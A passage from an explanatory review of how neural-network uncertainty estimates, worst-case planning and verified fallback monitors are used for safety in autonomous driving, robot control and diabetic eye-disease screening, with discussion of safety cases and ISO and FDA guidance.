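The thresholds must be in bits (base-2 logarithms), because seven equally likely classes have an entropy of 2.81 bits but only 1.95 with natural logarithms. The middle column follows from the entropy and shows how tolerant the rule is. The car keeps its full requested speed even when the network is split evenly among four of the seven layouts. When the network mistook hard right turns for easy left ones, its average entropy was 2.31 bits, which would slow the car only to 80% of the requested speed.

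The network was right on 75.5% of 184 test images, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary network and 56.5% for a Bayesian network using a Laplace approximation. Manchingal and colleagues report running it in the car's live control loop. On a regular track, the car mostly kept its requested speed for the first 35 seconds, then slowed in tighter or more ambiguous sections and sometimes almost stopped. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, it slowed for much of the run.

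The uncertainty score changed the car's speed in plausible places, but the test does not show that this made the car safer. The study does not report crashes, departures from the track or lap times, and no other network controlled the speed for comparison. The near-stops on an ordinary track would also be a problem on a public road, where a car that stops without an obvious reason may be hit from behind.

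### Planning for the worst plausible state

A car can also act as though the most dangerous plausible state were the true one. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tests this in the CARLA driving simulator on a car that keeps its lane while following another vehicle. The car's perception software estimates its distance to the vehicle ahead, its offset from the lane centre and its heading. A Bayesian neural network uses these estimates to generate many possible true states, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. If the estimated gap is 30 metres but the possible gaps range from 22 to 34, the car drives as though the gap were 22.

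The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three road shapes, six weather settings and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car finished all 54 safely. With its own perception, it finished only the nine in clear weather, and in the other 45 it either hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe. The corrected runs took on average only 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception, so the improvement didn't come from driving very slowly.

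In the 12 remaining failures, the true state lay outside the set of possible states. The set contained the true state 91.2% of the time on held-out data, but the study's safety proof holds only if it always does. The results also depended heavily on the steering controller. The correction prevented failure in all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and 6 with the third. A team therefore has to test an uncertainty estimate with the controller that will use it, rather than judge the estimate by its score alone.

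Ataei and Dhiman (2024), in *DADEE*, used uncertainty to set a robot's safety margin. Their simulated robot circled a couch without touching it or the walls while learning how its own body responds to commands. The uncertainty concerned those responses, as the simulation gave the robot its position and the obstacles. For each command, the controller computes a quantity $B$ that must stay positive for the robot to remain safe, and it allows the command only if

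$$\mathbb{E}[B]-c\sqrt{\text{Var}[B]}\ge\zeta$$

where $\zeta$ is a fixed margin and $c$ depends on the required probability of safety. For 90%, $c$ is 1.28. For 50% it is zero, so the variance has no effect.

The table gives the failure rate for steps in which a safety condition limited the robot's choice. An anchored ensemble pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior.

| Source of uncertainty | 50% required | 70% required | 90% required |
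|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.089 | 0.042 | 0.037 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.058 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| A second network that predicts the first one's errors | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Anchored ensemble plus error-predicting network | 0.044 | 0.027 | 0.003 |

Without an uncertainty estimate, the share was 0.242. The ensemble reduced it to 0.058 even at the 50% setting, where the controller ignores the variance, so much of that reduction probably came from better average predictions. Raising the setting from 50% to 90% cut the failures by more than a factor of ten, which is good evidence that the margin itself helps.

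When uncertainty was so high that no command met the condition, the controller retrained the network and, if that didn't help, scaled the uncertainty down until some command passed. This fallback is worrying because it could shrink the margin just when uncertainty was highest. A robot that can safely stop should do that instead. A control step also took 0.41 seconds on a desktop computer, too long for the camera system above.

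Ataei and Dhiman tested SWAG only on a curve-fitting task with one input, where its calibration error was 0.440, compared with 0.069 for their combined method. The network had 361 parameters and they drew only five samples, so the result is weak evidence of how SWAG would perform in a large vision network.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple one that engineers can prove safe under stated conditions. The simple controller takes over when the capable one would take a dangerous action. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to obstacle detection. Its safety layer groups lidar points into objects using geometry instead of a trained network. The layer is certain to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if the obstacle's height is at least $kx+b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend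 on the sensor and the algorithm. Engineers can use this guarantee to calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

This monitor compares the network's output with its own detections and brakes if the network has missed something. Because it doesn't need an uncertainty estimate, it can catch confident mistakes, which an entropy threshold lets through.

Bansal and colleagues tested the safety layer in CARLA by deliberately making the network miss a parked obstacle, with ten runs per setting. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in every run with the network alone and in none with the safety layer. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the car finished every run with the network alone, but an earlier version of the safety layer braked so often that the car finished only one run in ten. Letting the safety layer use the network's lane markings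 raised this to seven in ten.

In a separate simulation, the safety layer first sent the obstacle's location to the planner and let it find a new route. The car finished 29 of the 39 runs in which an obstacle was in its lane. Both simulations contained only static obstacles, and Bansal and colleagues say crossing traffic remains an open problem. Their proof would not have covered either of the fatal crashes described earlier.

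### Shared blind spots

If a monitor uses the same images and training data as the network it checks, it may fail on the same inputs. Suppose the network misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100. Both miss one obstacle in 100,000 if their failures are independent, but one in 2,000 if the monitor fails on half of the obstacles that the network misses. The problem is most severe when the network computes its own uncertainty score, because the features that make a moose look like a cyclist also make the network confident that it is one. Ensembles and SWAG reduce this problem only to the extent that their networks make different mistakes.

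Bansal and colleagues prove a related result for a monitor that uses information from inside the network. Suppose an image-processing step feeds both the obstacle detector and the monitor. If that step fails and makes the detector fail too, the fault spreads to the monitor with probability $f_3$, and a missed obstacle affects the planner with probability $f_1$. The chance of an unsafe plan is then $f_1f_3$, whereas it would be zero if the monitor didn't depend on that step. They therefore rule out monitors that use anything the detector depends on.

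The system is allowed to use lane markings because obstacle detection doesn't depend on them. But the two outputs can fail together even if neither depends on the other, for example when fog hides both the markings and the obstacle. The proof doesn't cover such joint failures, and using the lane markings makes them somewhat riskier.

The best reply to the objection is to add a second sensor that works differently. Fog or glare that defeats a camera may affect radar much less, and lidar measures the shape of a trailer whatever its colour. Bansal and colleagues don't fully separate their safety layer from their driving network, because both use lidar. The safety layer interprets the data differently, but a lidar failure would affect both, and they assume that sensors never fail. A second sensor also has weaknesses, so the team has to measure how often the two fail together.

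### Referring cases to a doctor

A clinic can send uncertain cases to a specialist because it doesn't need an answer within milliseconds. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Leveraging Uncertainty Information from Deep Neural Networks for Disease Detection*, using dropout to estimate the uncertainty of networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Setting aside the most uncertain images, up to 20% of the total depending on the network and dataset, was enough to exceed 85% sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes detected) and 80% specificity (the share of healthy eyes cleared) on the rest. Britain's National Health Service recommends these levels.

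The study simulated referral on archived images. It measured accuracy on the images the network kept, but no doctor reread the ones it referred, and the benefit to patients depends on those readings too. Suppose a network is wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans, and the 200 it refers include 60 of those errors. If doctors read all 200 correctly, 40 errors remain. If doctors are wrong on 10% of them, which is plausible for difficult scans, 60 remain. A clinic should also check whether doctors get slower or less accurate when they see mostly difficult scans, and whether they still question the scans the network keeps.

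### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. An uncertainty estimate can support one step of that argument, the claim that the system notices a certain kind of error. The case also has to show that the response works. Suppose the network makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, the monitor misses 10% of them, and the response fails in 5% of the rest. The rate of unhandled errors is

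$$\frac{0.1+0.9\times0.05}{1000}=0.000145\text{ per hour}$$

or about one in 6,900 hours.

Supporting even a modest claim about the monitor takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of dangerous errors, a team must test it on 299 independent errors, and it must catch them all. A hundred erroneous frames from the same encounter count as little more than one independent error. At one error per 1,000 hours, collecting 299 takes about 299,000 hours of driving. Teams therefore turn to simulation and deliberately introduced faults, and must argue in the safety case that the resulting errors resemble real ones.

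The claim also has to include the conditions it applies to, such as daylight, dry roads and known types of object. Low uncertainty outside those conditions is not evidence of safety. Bansal and colleagues write that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but can't guarantee safety. Citing ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software, they also write that safety standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable information from machine learning. If they are right, a neural network's uncertainty score can make the main driving software more cautious, but it can't replace the verified backup.

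### Standards and guidance

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by faults, such as a broken chip or a software bug. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. The Florida crash fits this description, because Tesla hadn't designed the emergency braking for crossing traffic. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not, and asks developers to reduce the risk from the hazardous ones. Uncertainty scores can help find unknown hazards if a team reviews the frames with the highest scores after each test drive. But this won't reveal confident errors, so the team also needs to review a random sample of frames.

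ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a specification for AI in road vehicles that builds on both standards. It covers data, system design, testing, operation and the evidence needed for a safety argument. That evidence could include an uncertainty monitor with a tested fallback.

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what manufacturers should submit before selling a medical device that uses AI, covering topics such as labelling, risk assessment, data, validation and monitoring after sale. It also encourages them to collect evidence on whether a device benefits different demographic groups similarly. Such evidence matters for referral because a threshold that works well overall may result in one group of patients being referred far more often than another.

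The document was still a draft in July 2026, and even a final version would not be legally binding. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make the authorised changes without a new submission for each one. A manufacturer that expects to retrain its network should include the referral threshold in the plan, because the old threshold may not suit the new network.
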